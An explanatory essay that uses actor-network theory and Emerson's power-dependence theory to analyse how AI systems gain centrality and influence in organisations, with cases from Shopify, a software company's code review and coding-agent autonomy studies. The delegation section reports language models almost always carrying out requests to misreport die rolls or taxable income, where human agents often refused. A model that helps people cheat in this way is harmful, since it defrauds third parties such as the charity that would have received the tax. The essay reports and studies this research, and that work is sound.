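# The influence of AI systems within networks of people, organisations and machines

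## What do centrality, dependence and influence mean in a network of people and machines?

A housing office that uses an AI system to handle complaints connects it to officials, tenants, letters, booking software, a contract and the system's supplier. Many other offices may connect the same system to their own staff, tenants and software. Actor-network theory, an approach in sociology, suits such mixed arrangements. Sociologists who use it explain social order by tracing links among people, things, texts and institutions without deciding in advance which of them matter, so they count machines as participants in social life from the start.

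People who discuss AI systems shared by many organisations tend to confuse centrality, dependence and influence. Centrality is how much of a mapped network connects through a given point. Dependence is what a user would still lose if a system went away and they switched to the best substitute. Influence is the difference a system makes to what others decide or do. The evidence for centrality is a map of the network, for dependence it is a real or imagined removal of the system, and for influence it is a comparison of decisions made with and without the system.

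Suppose tenants write to a housing office about damp, broken boilers and stuck lifts. An AI assistant condenses each letter to a paragraph, and an official reads the paragraph and decides how soon to send a repair crew. The model is the trained system that turns a letter into a paragraph. The provider is the company that supplies the model, sets its price and retires old versions. If the office also connects the model to the booking software and lets it schedule the crew, the office has an AI agent, which is a model set up to take actions with tools. An office can change models and stay with the same provider, or give up the agent and keep the model, so saying that it "relies on AI" doesn't specify whether it relies on the model, the provider or the agent.

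### Where actor-network theory came from

Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, traces the theory to the late 1970s, when several sociologists went into laboratories to watch scientists at work. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar did so at the Salk Institute in California and published *Laboratory Life* in 1979. Their observations, and those of Michel Callon and John Law in their own studies, fitted badly with the usual sociological categories. *Networks*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, takes *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (Latour and Callon, 1981) as the starting point of the theory proper. In that paper, Latour and Callon declined to fix beforehand which actors are large and which are small, and followed the actors as they built their own scale.

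Much of this work was done at the École des Mines, an engineering school in Paris outside the sociological establishment. While working there, Madeleine Akrich studied electricity networks in rich and poor countries, and in 1992 she and Latour published a short vocabulary for describing people and things in the same terms. Lancaster University's *Actor Network Resource Alphabetical List* still includes it.

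In *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, Law (1992) asks how some organisations and people come to look immense and permanent when they can suddenly collapse. He proposes that "Napoleons are no different in kind to small-time hustlers", so sociologists have to explain how the powerful grew instead of taking their size as given. In his account, a powerful organisation is a large number of people, machines, texts, buildings and sums of money that somebody has to hold together, although any of them may break, leave or refuse. In a lecture, for example, the overhead projector enlarges what the lecturer has to say and gives the students no comparable way to answer back, which helps in a small way to make one person a lecturer and the others an audience.

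### Actant, translation, black box, mediator

An actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action. Latour and Callon borrowed the word from the semiotics of A. J. Greimas because "actor" suggests a person. The test is to imagine the scene with the thing and without it. An official might get through forty complaints before lunch with the assistant and fifteen without it. The assistant is therefore an actant, and so are the booking software and the paper form some tenants still fill in. Calling something an actant does not imply that it has wishes or understanding. These sociologists and their critics have long disputed whether making such a difference counts as action in any fuller sense.

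In this literature, translation is the process by which one participant redefines what others want and comes to speak or act for them. According to Lezaun, Callon took the term from the philosopher Michel Serres, who held that any act of communication alters the message it carries. Latour and Callon included many means of translation, from negotiation and calculation to persuasion and violence. Summarising a letter is a mild case. For example, a tenant writes two pages to her housing office about mould in a bedroom, four unreturned phone calls, her daughter's asthma, and her wish that somebody would admit the office was at fault. The summary on the official's screen mentions only the mould and a request for repair. The office then treats her as someone who wants a repair, even if nobody intended this. The summary stands in for her in the priority list and the monthly figures, and the unreturned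 calls appear in neither.

In sociology, a black box is an arrangement that works well enough that people pay attention only to what goes in and what comes out. Law's example is a television, which viewers treat as a single object until it fails, when they have to deal with its components and a repairer. Similarly, the official treats the assistant as a button until its paragraphs come out twice as long one morning. The office then learns that a consultant wrote an instruction for the model last year, that the provider has just replaced the model version, and that a clause in the contract allows this. Engineers also use "black box" for a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. The sociological sense concerns attention, since the housing office could have read the instruction and the contract at any time but had no reason to.

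Latour later distinguished intermediaries, which pass on what they receive unchanged, from mediators, which alter it in ways that are hard to predict from the input. A scanner that puts an image of the tenant's letter into the case file is an intermediary for the official's purposes. The assistant is a mediator because its summary leaves out part of the letter, and the model determines which part. Many models will also produce a somewhat different paragraph if an official submits the same letter twice. A scanner can become a mediator too, for example if it drops every second page.

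The difficult case is a mediator that people treat as an intermediary. An official who says "I've read her complaint" after reading only the assistant's paragraph about it is doing this, and the habit is easy to keep when the black box works smoothly. But the assistant can be a mediator without causing harm or even affecting repairs, since it may leave out only what the official would have ignored anyway.

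### Centrality and the two meanings of "network"

Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, wrote that four things about actor-network theory did not work: the word "actor", the word "network", the word "theory" and the hyphen. According to a text that Schultz (1998) posted to the mailing list nettime, the theory "has very little to do with the study of social networks", meaning the research that counts who is connected to whom and how often. In that research the analyst starts with a set of points and then records the links between them, whereas in actor-network theory the points themselves change as they connect. *Networks* gives the example of a drug molecule, whose properties differ in a pure sample, in a tablet and in a patient's body, so the analyst cannot list the properties first and add the relations afterwards.

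Centrality is a concept from the research on points and links, and it depends on what someone chooses to put on the map. If the map of the housing office contains only letters, and every letter passes through the assistant, then the assistant is as central as possible. If the map also includes the telephone line and the front desk, where tenants talk to a person, the assistant's share of the traffic may drop to half. If the map shows providers and covers every office in the country, the busiest point may be a company that no tenant has heard of. The theory helps with choosing what to include, because under it the map should cover machines, forms and contracts as well as people.

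A map of this kind shows that something passes through a point, but not how badly anyone needs that point or what happens to a complaint on the way through.

### Emerson's account of dependence

The classic source on dependence is Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson criticised researchers for treating power as a possession, ranking the people in a town by how much of it they had, and calling the ranking a power structure. He argued that saying somebody has power is empty unless one also says over whom. In his account, power belongs to a relation between two parties, and one party's power over the other rests on what the other needs from it.

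In Emerson's definition, A depends on B more the more A cares about goals that B can help A reach, and less the more easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of doing so. A house builder depends more on a loan agency the more he wants the house, and less if other lenders will advance him the money on decent terms. Emerson specified only the direction of the two effects and left how they combine as an empirical question.

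Power then follows. Emerson defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to the dependence of B on A:

Pab = Dba

Each party usually needs something from the other, so a second equation, Pba = Dab, sets B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B. The difference between the two powers is the power advantage. If they are equal, the advantage is zero, but Emerson insisted that each side may still have strong power over the other.

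Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. A provider that has never raised its price may therefore have a great deal of power over the housing office or hardly any. Emerson's parties are people or groups with goals, so the other party in the office's relationship is the provider rather than the model, which makes no demands.

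Alternatives strongly affect dependence, as some invented figures show. Suppose the assistant saves the office 100 hours of reading a month and a rival product would save 90. The office uses its assistant all day, but its dependence is 10 hours a month plus the one-off effort of switching. Without the rival, the fallback would be reading every letter in full, and dependence would be 100 hours a month even though the daily work had not changed.

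Emerson also explained why position and dependence so often go together. He imagined two children who have only each other to play with. A third moves in nearby and befriends the first but not the second. The first now has an alternative and the second has none, and Emerson predicted that the first would slowly come to dominate, without either of them necessarily understanding why. His adult version is a single lender and many builders who are connected only through it. The lender is central and the builders are dependent for the same reason, which is that the builders have nobody else to borrow from. If a second lender opens across the street, each builder becomes less dependent on the first, even though the first may keep all its customers and its position in the network.

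In Emerson's account, a weaker party can restore the balance in four ways, and the housing office could try any of them. It can care less about what the provider offers, for example by having only the long letters summarised. It can find other sources, such as a second supplier or officials who stay in practice at reading complaints. It can make itself more valuable to the provider, perhaps as a customer whose name helps attract others. Or it can bargain jointly with other offices, so that the provider cannot play them off against each other. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until the demands no longer bother it. An office might decide that it always preferred the provider's format, for example, but it would be just as dependent.

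### Influence as a comparison

The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* credits Robert Dahl (1957) with the idea that power over B consists in causing B to do something B would not otherwise do. This definition compares what happened with a course of events that did not take place. Influence, as defined above, involves the same comparison but does not require a demand, as Emerson's kind of power does. Nobody asked the official to overlook a child's asthma, but if the crew comes in March and would have come in January had the official read the letter, the assistant has influenced the date.

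To find out, the office could take a few hundred old complaints, have some officials decide from the full letters and similar officials decide from the paragraphs, and count how often the dates differ. It would need to correct this count, because two officials who read the same letter will sometimes disagree too. The comparison also depends on what the assistant replaced. The paragraphs may look like a source of error if officials used to read every page carefully, but like an improvement if they used to skim the letters.

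Influence is narrower than being an actant, which only requires making a difference to a course of action. An assistant that halves reading time is an actant, but if the decisions stay the same, it has not influenced them.

A system can therefore have one of the three properties without another. Suppose the housing office sends every complaint through the assistant, which makes the assistant central on the map, but most complaints are half a page long. If the assistant fails, the officials can read the letters themselves, spend an extra minute on each and still finish work at the usual time, so the office hardly depends on it.

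A pensions office might have a hundred thousand handwritten forms, a fixed rule for who qualifies, and a model that types up the forms for clerks to check against the record. The office has no spare staff and would fall months behind without the model, so it depends heavily on it. But the model has no influence on who gets paid or how much, because the rule determines that, and the same people would receive the same amounts if clerks typed every form. The model does have a lot of influence on when people get paid, so a claim about influence has to name the decision.

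A third combination is influence without centrality or dependence, which neither a map of daily traffic nor a trial shutdown would reveal. Suppose a manager in the housing office asks a chatbot to draft criteria for what counts as an urgent repair, pastes them into the staff handbook and never uses the chatbot again. The chatbot handles no complaints, and any of several rival products could have drafted the criteria, but those criteria may decide the order of repairs for years.

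## How does something become a point that everyone must pass through?

The housing office's AI assistant sits between tenants and officials because a manager put it there, and the manager could remove it next month. A position in a network is stronger when others can't reach their own goals without going through it. Actor-network theorists call such a position an obligatory passage point. Michel Callon used a study of scallop fishing to explain how one comes about and how it can fail.

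### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three researchers who wanted to restock the bay of St Brieuc in Brittany with scallops. Scallops had become a Christmas delicacy in France, and starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the stock at Brest. St Brieuc did better, partly because its scallops lose their coral (the orange roe) in spring and summer. Customers preferred scallops with coral, so the boats stayed in port for half the year. Even so, the catch there was falling.

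The three researchers worked for CNEXO, a French public body that studied marine resources. On a trip to Japan they had seen scallop farmers hang collectors in the sea, where larvae attached themselves and grew safe from predators. The farmers then spread the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. The researchers' report on this method dominated a conference of scientists and fishermen's representatives at Brest in 1972. Nobody knew whether the method would work in France, because the St Brieuc species differs from the Japanese one and the fishermen had only ever seen the adult scallops they caught in their dredges.

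Callon divided what followed into four moments, which overlapped in practice. He described scallops and people in the same vocabulary, so larvae "refuse" a collector and researchers "negotiate" with the larvae, but he didn't mean that scallops have motives.

The researchers did their problematisation mostly in articles and reports, where they asked whether the local larvae anchor themselves and set out who ought to care about the answer. They first defined what everyone else wanted. Fishermen would dredge the bay until no scallops were left if nobody stopped them, but supposedly understood their long-term interest in a lasting stock. Scientific colleagues knew nothing about these scallops and wished to learn. The scallops "wanted" to survive and multiply. The researchers then argued that each party faced an obstacle. Predators threatened the larvae, the fishermen were ruining themselves for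 quick profit, and the colleagues had no observations from the sea itself. To overcome these obstacles, all of them needed an answer to the question of anchoring, and therefore had to go through the researchers' own programme.

The argument needs both moves, because fishermen would not need these three researchers if they didn't care about the catch in ten years' time or could restock the bay by some other method. Neither move required anyone's agreement at this stage, since the researchers had only made a hypothesis about what an average fisherman wanted.

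Callon called the second moment interessement, from the Latin for "to be between". One party puts something between its intended allies and anyone else who might claim them. For the larvae, this was a line of submerged collectors, each holding a fine net bag with a support inside. The bag let water through, kept starfish out and young scallops in, and protected the scallops from currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, it was a series of meetings with graphs of the declining stock and accounts of the Japanese success. For the colleagues, it was a literature review showing how little anyone knew.

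In the third moment, enrolment, the others accept the roles offered to them. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. Of the researchers' six lines, four worked properly at first. Larvae attached better in the inner bay, where the tide runs weakly, and within five metres of the bottom. They let go when anything disturbed the lines. Straw, broom and vegetable horsehair made poor supports because they stopped the water circulating. The colleagues accepted their role in return for credit for earlier work that had predicted anchoring. The fishermen's representatives agreed in advance, without discussion.

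Mobilisation concerns who speaks for whom. About a hundred larvae represented the whole stock of the bay, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and the scientists at a conference represented their field. Callon compared counting the larvae to counting ballots. The researchers turned the larvae into numbers and then into curves, which they took to an amphitheatre in Brest in November 1974. There they could state that the species anchors and that the fishermen want to restock the bay, and their audience accepted both claims.

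### Empty collectors and a Christmas Eve raid

In later years the researchers put out their nets again, but the collectors stayed empty. They blamed the water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, but the first anchorages might have been an accident. The scallops from the one good year were growing on the seabed inside a protective concrete belt. One Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen went in and took them, even though the fishermen's delegates had backed the long-term plan.

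Callon calls this dissidence, meaning that those a spokesman represents stop behaving as he said they would. Colleagues, the laboratory's director and the funders grew sceptical. The researchers began changing the collectors and campaigning to educate the fishermen, and Callon's story stops there. Earlier in the paper, though, he reports that ten years after the conference there was certified knowledge about the scallops, a community of specialists, and an organised group of St Brieuc fishermen who by 1984 earned about £25,000 a year for five hours' work a week over six months. The project produced all this, although the researchers did not keep the position they held in 1974.

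A passage point holds only while other people keep the goals ascribed to them and have no other route to them. On Christmas Eve neither condition held, because the fishermen preferred an immediate sale to a future stock and could reach the reserve with a dredge. The researchers therefore had to maintain their position every year with new nets, new larvae and new persuasion. The fishermen's consent, which had taken the researchers the least effort to get, also proved weak. Callon remarked that the fishermen's earlier silence meant only that they hadn't interrupted their delegates' negotiations.

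His method has a weakness, which he partly acknowledged. He followed the three researchers and included only the parties they named. His sources were their reports, records of meetings and about twenty interviews with leading participants, so the ordinary fishermen appear mainly as others defined them until they raid the reserve. Anyone who follows a chief executive through an AI project will likewise see the staff mainly as others define them.

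### Shopify's memo

Shopify, a Canadian company, makes software for online shops. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, sent staff a memo about AI in late March 2025. He posted it publicly in early April because, he wrote, it was already leaking.

Both moves appear in Shopify's memo. Lütke wrote that a company growing by 20 to 40% a year needs everyone to improve at least as fast just to keep their place, and that its top performers said they wanted this kind of environment. He then ruled out the alternatives. He thought opting out of AI was not feasible, though staff were "welcome to try", and would probably lead to stagnation. More concretely, he required teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more staff or resources.

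Under Shopify's rule, a team that wants a new colleague must first try to do the work with AI, even if AI turns out to be useless for the job. The team passes by showing convincingly that AI failed. Consultants objected in Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* that nobody can prove a negative, and if the rule were taken literally, no team would ever pass. In practice, a manager has to decide when a team has tried hard enough, which gives that manager much of the power that the rule seems to give to AI.

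Interessement at Shopify consisted partly of giving employees generous access to AI. The memo offered ready-to-use coding tools, and *From Memo to Movement*, an interview with Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, on the website of the investor First Round, describes unlimited spending on AI and a leaderboard of the heaviest users. Shopify also put pressure on employees by adding questions about AI to performance and peer reviews. Together with the headcount rule, these measures made AI easy to choose and made it harder to hire another person, its main competitor.

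The terms then shifted, as they had with the larvae. According to Thawar, Shopify deliberately departed from the headcount rule, so that teams which showed they were using AI more would get more resources. He also first told Lütke that the company could take 75 interns, then said it could take 1,000. For mobilisation, Shopify has a dashboard of who uses which AI tools, and the company's analysis found that people who used them tended to have more impact. That may only mean that energetic employees do more of everything. Future versions of the analysis will be even harder to interpret, because reviewers now also rate how "AI reflexive" their colleagues are.

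Some people went through the passage point without doing what it was for, a form of dissidence that the scallop study lacks. In September 2026 Lütke complained about "slop grenades", Shopify's name for AI output that an employee passes to a colleague without reading it. One of his examples, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (2026), is an employee who complies fully with a rule to use AI by asking an agent for a code change, but approves the change after a glance and leaves the checking to others.

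The problem extends beyond Shopify. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*, cites a survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of those surveyed, 52.7% admitted sending colleagues polished but deficient AI work, and workers were more likely to do so where their organisation encouraged AI use. These self-reports can't show that the encouragement was the cause. She also describes how Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, retreated from his 2025 announcement that teams could add staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work. In May 2026 he admitted that he had got carried away.

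By October 2026 Lütke was saying that he no longer had to enforce either the headcount rule or the review question. In Search Engine Journal's *Shopify CEO* (2026), an account of a podcast interview, he adds that he doesn't know whether the question is still in the reviews and that the answers never mattered. Perhaps using AI has become so normal at Shopify that the rules don't need enforcing, or they may have lapsed without anyone announcing it. The AI sceptics, whom Lütke described as trying to "lay low", could settle this, but they are keeping quiet, as the fishermen did before Christmas.

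Callon's scheme fits Lütke's memo poorly in two ways. First, Callon's researchers had to make others need them because they couldn't give anyone orders, whereas Lütke employs the people he was addressing. Callon did include "pure and simple force" among the means of interessement, but when a boss closes off the alternatives himself, the employment contract explains most of what follows. Second, many of Shopify's staff had taken up AI before anybody required it. Thawar says that its engineers were using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and that adoption soon reached 80%.

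### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal records of an unnamed, mid-sized business-software company with several hundred engineers and no limit on AI spending. These records are much better evidence of what a mandate changes, which interviews with executives can't show. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by adopting AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

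Developers took up AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's monthly output before and after starting. Colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months showed what would have happened anyway. The estimates rest on the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted the tools and 113 never did, according to the usage logs. In the simplest model,

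log(pull requests) = own baseline + β1 × adopted + β2 × after mandate + error

"Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and "after mandate" is 1 in months after the announcement. The estimate of β1 is 0.354, or about 42% more pull requests, and the estimate of β2 is 0.093, or about 10% more.

The study's preferred, stricter estimate compares developers only with colleagues in the same calendar month. By this measure, output rises about 12% when a developer starts using AI, and the gain grows with use to 1.46 times the earlier output by April 2026. The raw average more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, but this includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The tools were not assigned at random, and two other methods give smaller average effects (0.13 and 0.16 on the same logarithmic scale) that miss the usual threshold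 for statistical significance, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

This fits Callon's distinction between a plan on paper and an alliance that holds well. The announcement changed little on the day, and output rose as developers took up the tools one by one and kept using them. But the small β2 doesn't show that the mandate was useless, because most developers began using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, in the wave of adoption that the mandate caused, and their gains count as effects of adoption in the model.

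The target resembles the count of larvae because the chief technology officer let merged pull requests stand for productivity. Such a count can encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces, but he and his colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. They could not measure what the added code was worth. Adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, a result roughly equivalent to the empty collectors. The newer repositories also use newer technology, so the age of the code may not explain the difference.

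It is less clear that AI was obligatory there. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, yet a fifth of the developers in the sample had no recorded use of the tools. Some of them may have left before the tools arrived, and 36 had at least one pull request with the AI label. The logs don't record what consequences the rest faced for refusing, what developers wanted, what managers offered them or how anyone objected, so an analyst has to read interessement and enrolment into a list of first-use dates. Used this way, Callon's terms name the stages of a rollout but don't explain why people went along with it.

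At this company, the clearest change in a point that everyone must pass through was in human review. At the start, at least one person reviewed 89% of pull requests, so human review was close to a requirement. The number of pull requests then grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, which roughly doubled the load per reviewer. Human review fell to 68% of pull requests, and review by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without any comment stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure does not capture defects that take a long time to appear or code that becomes hard to maintain.

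It is uncertain how far this holds elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a lower rate of human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

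### Popular products, monopolies and bottlenecks

What happens to people who don't use a product shows whether it is a passage point or merely popular. If a developer who ignores the favourite coding assistant gets the same assignments and promotions as colleagues who use it, the assistant is merely popular. This was probably true of Copilot at Shopify before the memo. After the memo, an employee who avoided AI altogether had to expect questions about it in the next review.

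Shopify made AI use compulsory without giving any one seller a monopoly. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Shopify’s strategy for AI-first engineering* (2026) lists Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Gemini Jules among Shopify engineers' tools. Staff can also reach many models through one internal gateway, which lets the company track spending and lets users switch between models. A provider could therefore lose its place there while AI use stayed compulsory. A company that is the only seller of something nobody needs has a monopoly but no passage point. Monopolies and passage points reinforce each other when one product is the only way to meet a requirement, and more so when lock-in makes that product hard to leave.

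A technical bottleneck is the step with the least capacity, which sets the pace for everything behind it. Human review was a bottleneck in the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. The company responded by sending work around the reviewers, which it could do only because human review was not strictly obligatory. An AI reviewer that answers within seconds is not a bottleneck, but it would be a passage point if the software refused to merge anything without its approval. The 84% coverage figure doesn't show whether the software does this. That depends on what happens when the AI reviewer objects and the developer wants to merge anyway.

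## What changes when work is delegated to a machine?

The software company that He and colleagues studied has delegated much of its code review to AI tools. Delegation means having another person or a machine do a task in one's place. Managers often see it as a way to save labour, but it also creates new work for people, changes how often somebody has to attend to the task, and shifts many small decisions to whoever or whatever carries it out. Bruno Latour explained most of these effects through the example of a door, decades before anyone could delegate work to a language model.

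### Latour's door

Latour (1992), in *Where are the missing masses?*, describes a notice he saw one freezing February day on the door of La Halle aux Cuirs in Paris. It read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". The groom was an automatic door closer that had stopped working.

Latour works out what a machine does by writing two lists, one of the work people would have to do without it and one of the work they do with it. His first example is a door hinge, which lets people enter a building with a gentle push instead of breaking through the wall and bricking up the hole behind them. The lists show how large a difference a thing makes, whereas the test for an actant establishes only whether it makes one. For the housing office's AI assistant, one list would contain forty letters to read in full. The other would contain forty paragraphs to read, along with the easily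 forgotten hours that staff spend writing instructions for the assistant and correcting its mistakes.

A hinge doesn't close the door, and visitors tend to leave it open. The historians could train every visitor or hire a porter. With a porter, they have to discipline one person instead of hundreds, but the door stays open if he falls asleep or wanders off. Latour points out that the hinge turns a large effort into a small one, whereas the historians have to pay and supervise a porter all day for a task that takes one push. Once a carpenter has fitted the hinge, it needs only a little oil, but a porter who has been reliable for two months may fail the next day, so the historians have to keep supervising him.

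A strong spring could replace the porter and would close the door every time, but by slamming it. Visitors would have to go through quickly and keep their distance from the person in front, or get a bloody nose. People who work in the building learn to do this, but strangers don't know to until the door hits them. Latour uses Madeleine Akrich's term "prescription" for the behaviour that a machine requires of its users. The less skill the engineers build into the closer, the more skill its users need. A weaker spring hurts nobody but may leave the door ajar.

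The door closer Latour admired most adds a hydraulic piston, which stores energy from whoever pushes the door open and releases it slowly. Because everyone who goes through supplies some of this energy, his colleagues called the arrangement an obligatory passage point. This closer is safe for strangers, but it works only if people push hard enough. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in unaided, and people carrying parcels or moving furniture also had trouble.

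A machine's prescriptions therefore determine who can't use it. An assistant that summarises typed letters may work badly for tenants who write by hand, send a photograph of the damp with a two-word caption, or write in their third language. This can happen without anyone at the office intending it, just as the door kept out grandmothers without being designed to.

### Scripts and the people who ignore them

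Latour describes a car that sounds an alarm until he buckles his seat belt, and considers a design in which a sensor stops the engine from starting until the belt is fastened. The engineers want every driver of a moving car to wear a belt, an aim he calls their programme of action. In his story, the design irritates him so much that he tells his mechanics to disconnect the sensor from the ignition switch. The engineers respond with a belt that closes around the driver when the car door shuts. Latour calls the users' contrary course an antiprogramme, and he argues that every part of a complicated machine is there to counter one. He compares studying only the machine to watching half the court during a tennis match.

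Users can defeat even an ingenious design. Some tenants in Berlin forgot to lock the street door behind them, so blacksmiths made a key with the same shape at both ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant can't pull the key back out. To retrieve it, they have to push it through the lock and turn it from the inside, which locks the door. But a tenant can turn the key while the door is still open, and the bolt then stops the door from closing.

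Akrich calls what designers build into an object a script. Designers make assumptions about who will use it, what those people can do and what they want, and the object works as planned only if actual users resemble the imagined ones. Latour also distinguishes imagined users from actual ones, and he thinks the gap between them can be anything from nothing to enormous. The script for the housing office's assistant may assume that officials open the full letter whenever a paragraph looks odd, but an official with sixty complaints to get through may never open one. Shopify's "slop grenades" show the same gap, because the script for an AI coding tool assumes that employees read the code before passing it on.

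### Who fills the gaps in an instruction

A hydraulic closer does what its engineers settled in advance, and the same push produces the same result. A language model has to interpret instructions in words, which nearly always leave something out. In Latour's comparison over time, an AI assistant falls between the hinge and the porter, because the office installs it once but has to go on supervising it. Good summaries of last month's letters don't guarantee good ones tomorrow, when a letter may be unlike any before it or the provider may have replaced the model.

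Suppose the housing office wants a machine to decide which complaints are urgent. The manager could write a fixed rule that marks a letter as urgent if it mentions a smell of gas, a lack of heating or water near a socket. The manager then has to decide in advance everything that counts as urgent. This rule would miss a complaint from an elderly man on the sixth floor whose lift has stopped, but anyone who reads the rule can see that it leaves out such cases.

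Alternatively, the office could train a model to learn a rule from two thousand old letters and the priority that officials gave to each. The choices of those officials, and of whoever selected the letters, then settle what the office has not specified. If the officials used to answer well-written letters sooner, the model may do the same, though nobody asked for this. Because no one wrote the rule down, the office has to test the model on new letters to find this out.

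The manager could instead give the model a goal, such as putting serious cases first. This takes less writing than a rule, but the manager also decides less, because the model's training, which the provider controls, determines what counts as serious. The model could rank cases by danger to health, by the consequences of delay or by how angry the tenant sounds, and the manager may not know which until somebody compares the ranked list with the tenants' letters.

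A person's goal can change when they delegate work to a machine. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour gives the example of a man who means only to injure somebody but wants to kill once he has a gun. Neither his original aim nor the gun alone explains the change. A milder case would be a manager who asks an AI system for help with urgent complaints, receives a ranking of every complaint in the queue, and starts planning the whole month's repairs by it.

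Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a rough measure of how many decisions people leave to a coding agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The study excludes sessions in which no person takes part while the agent works, which make up a substantial share of use.

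### Delegation and cheating

People may ask for things that they wouldn't spell out when they can leave the details open. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a task that psychologists and economists often use to measure cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for every point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

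In one study, researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report die rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. In another study, of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did, whichever method they were offered. The share of honest participants was almost the same in both studies.

| How the participant reported | What counted as honest | Honest share |
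|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | Every report matched the roll | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six outcomes | Every rule gave the true number | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | The set whose reports all matched the rolls | about 50% |
| Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | The position for accuracy | about 15% |

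Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the harm cheating does to people's view of themselves. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to admit to cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. All three methods in the experiment ran on simple programs. The one behind the dial, for example, raised individual numbers at random until they added up to a target that depended on the setting. Participants who chose the dial did not have to think about which rolls the program would change.

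The 15% figure needs care, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and moving a single notch from it counted as partial cheating. The main results still held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they labelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". But both versions offered profit as an ordinary setting, which some participants may have taken as permission. The fall from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, suggests that delegating makes some people less honest even when they have to spell out their instructions.

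In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly as often as under explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. Being able to write vaguely was therefore not enough to produce the dial's effect, at least with a task this simple.

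The larger difference was in what the agents did. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, with a financial reward for following instructions. When an instruction asked for full cheating, about half of them refused and reported honestly, while language models nearly always complied. In a later version, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, compared with about 60 to 95% for the models. Human agents can refuse to cheat, and people who delegated to these models mostly lost that check.

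The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer systems have since replaced all four, so these rates may not apply to current models. The results on preventing the cheating may stay relevant for longer. The researchers added one of three messages either to the model's standing instructions or to the end of the participant's request. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness changed little except with GPT-4. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the request, worked best. Making the models honest therefore required someone to write a rule almost as specific as the ones that participants avoided writing when they turned the dial.

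### How much people hand over with experience

Outside the laboratory, people choose how much to delegate and can change their minds. The best measurements come from coding agents, which record every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

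Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, only in a different way. But users interrupt only when they notice something, so the records can't show how many mistakes they missed.

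The increase with experience may also be smaller than it looks. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time the study appeared took about five a day. The experienced group therefore consists of very heavy users, who may have wanted an independent agent from the start.

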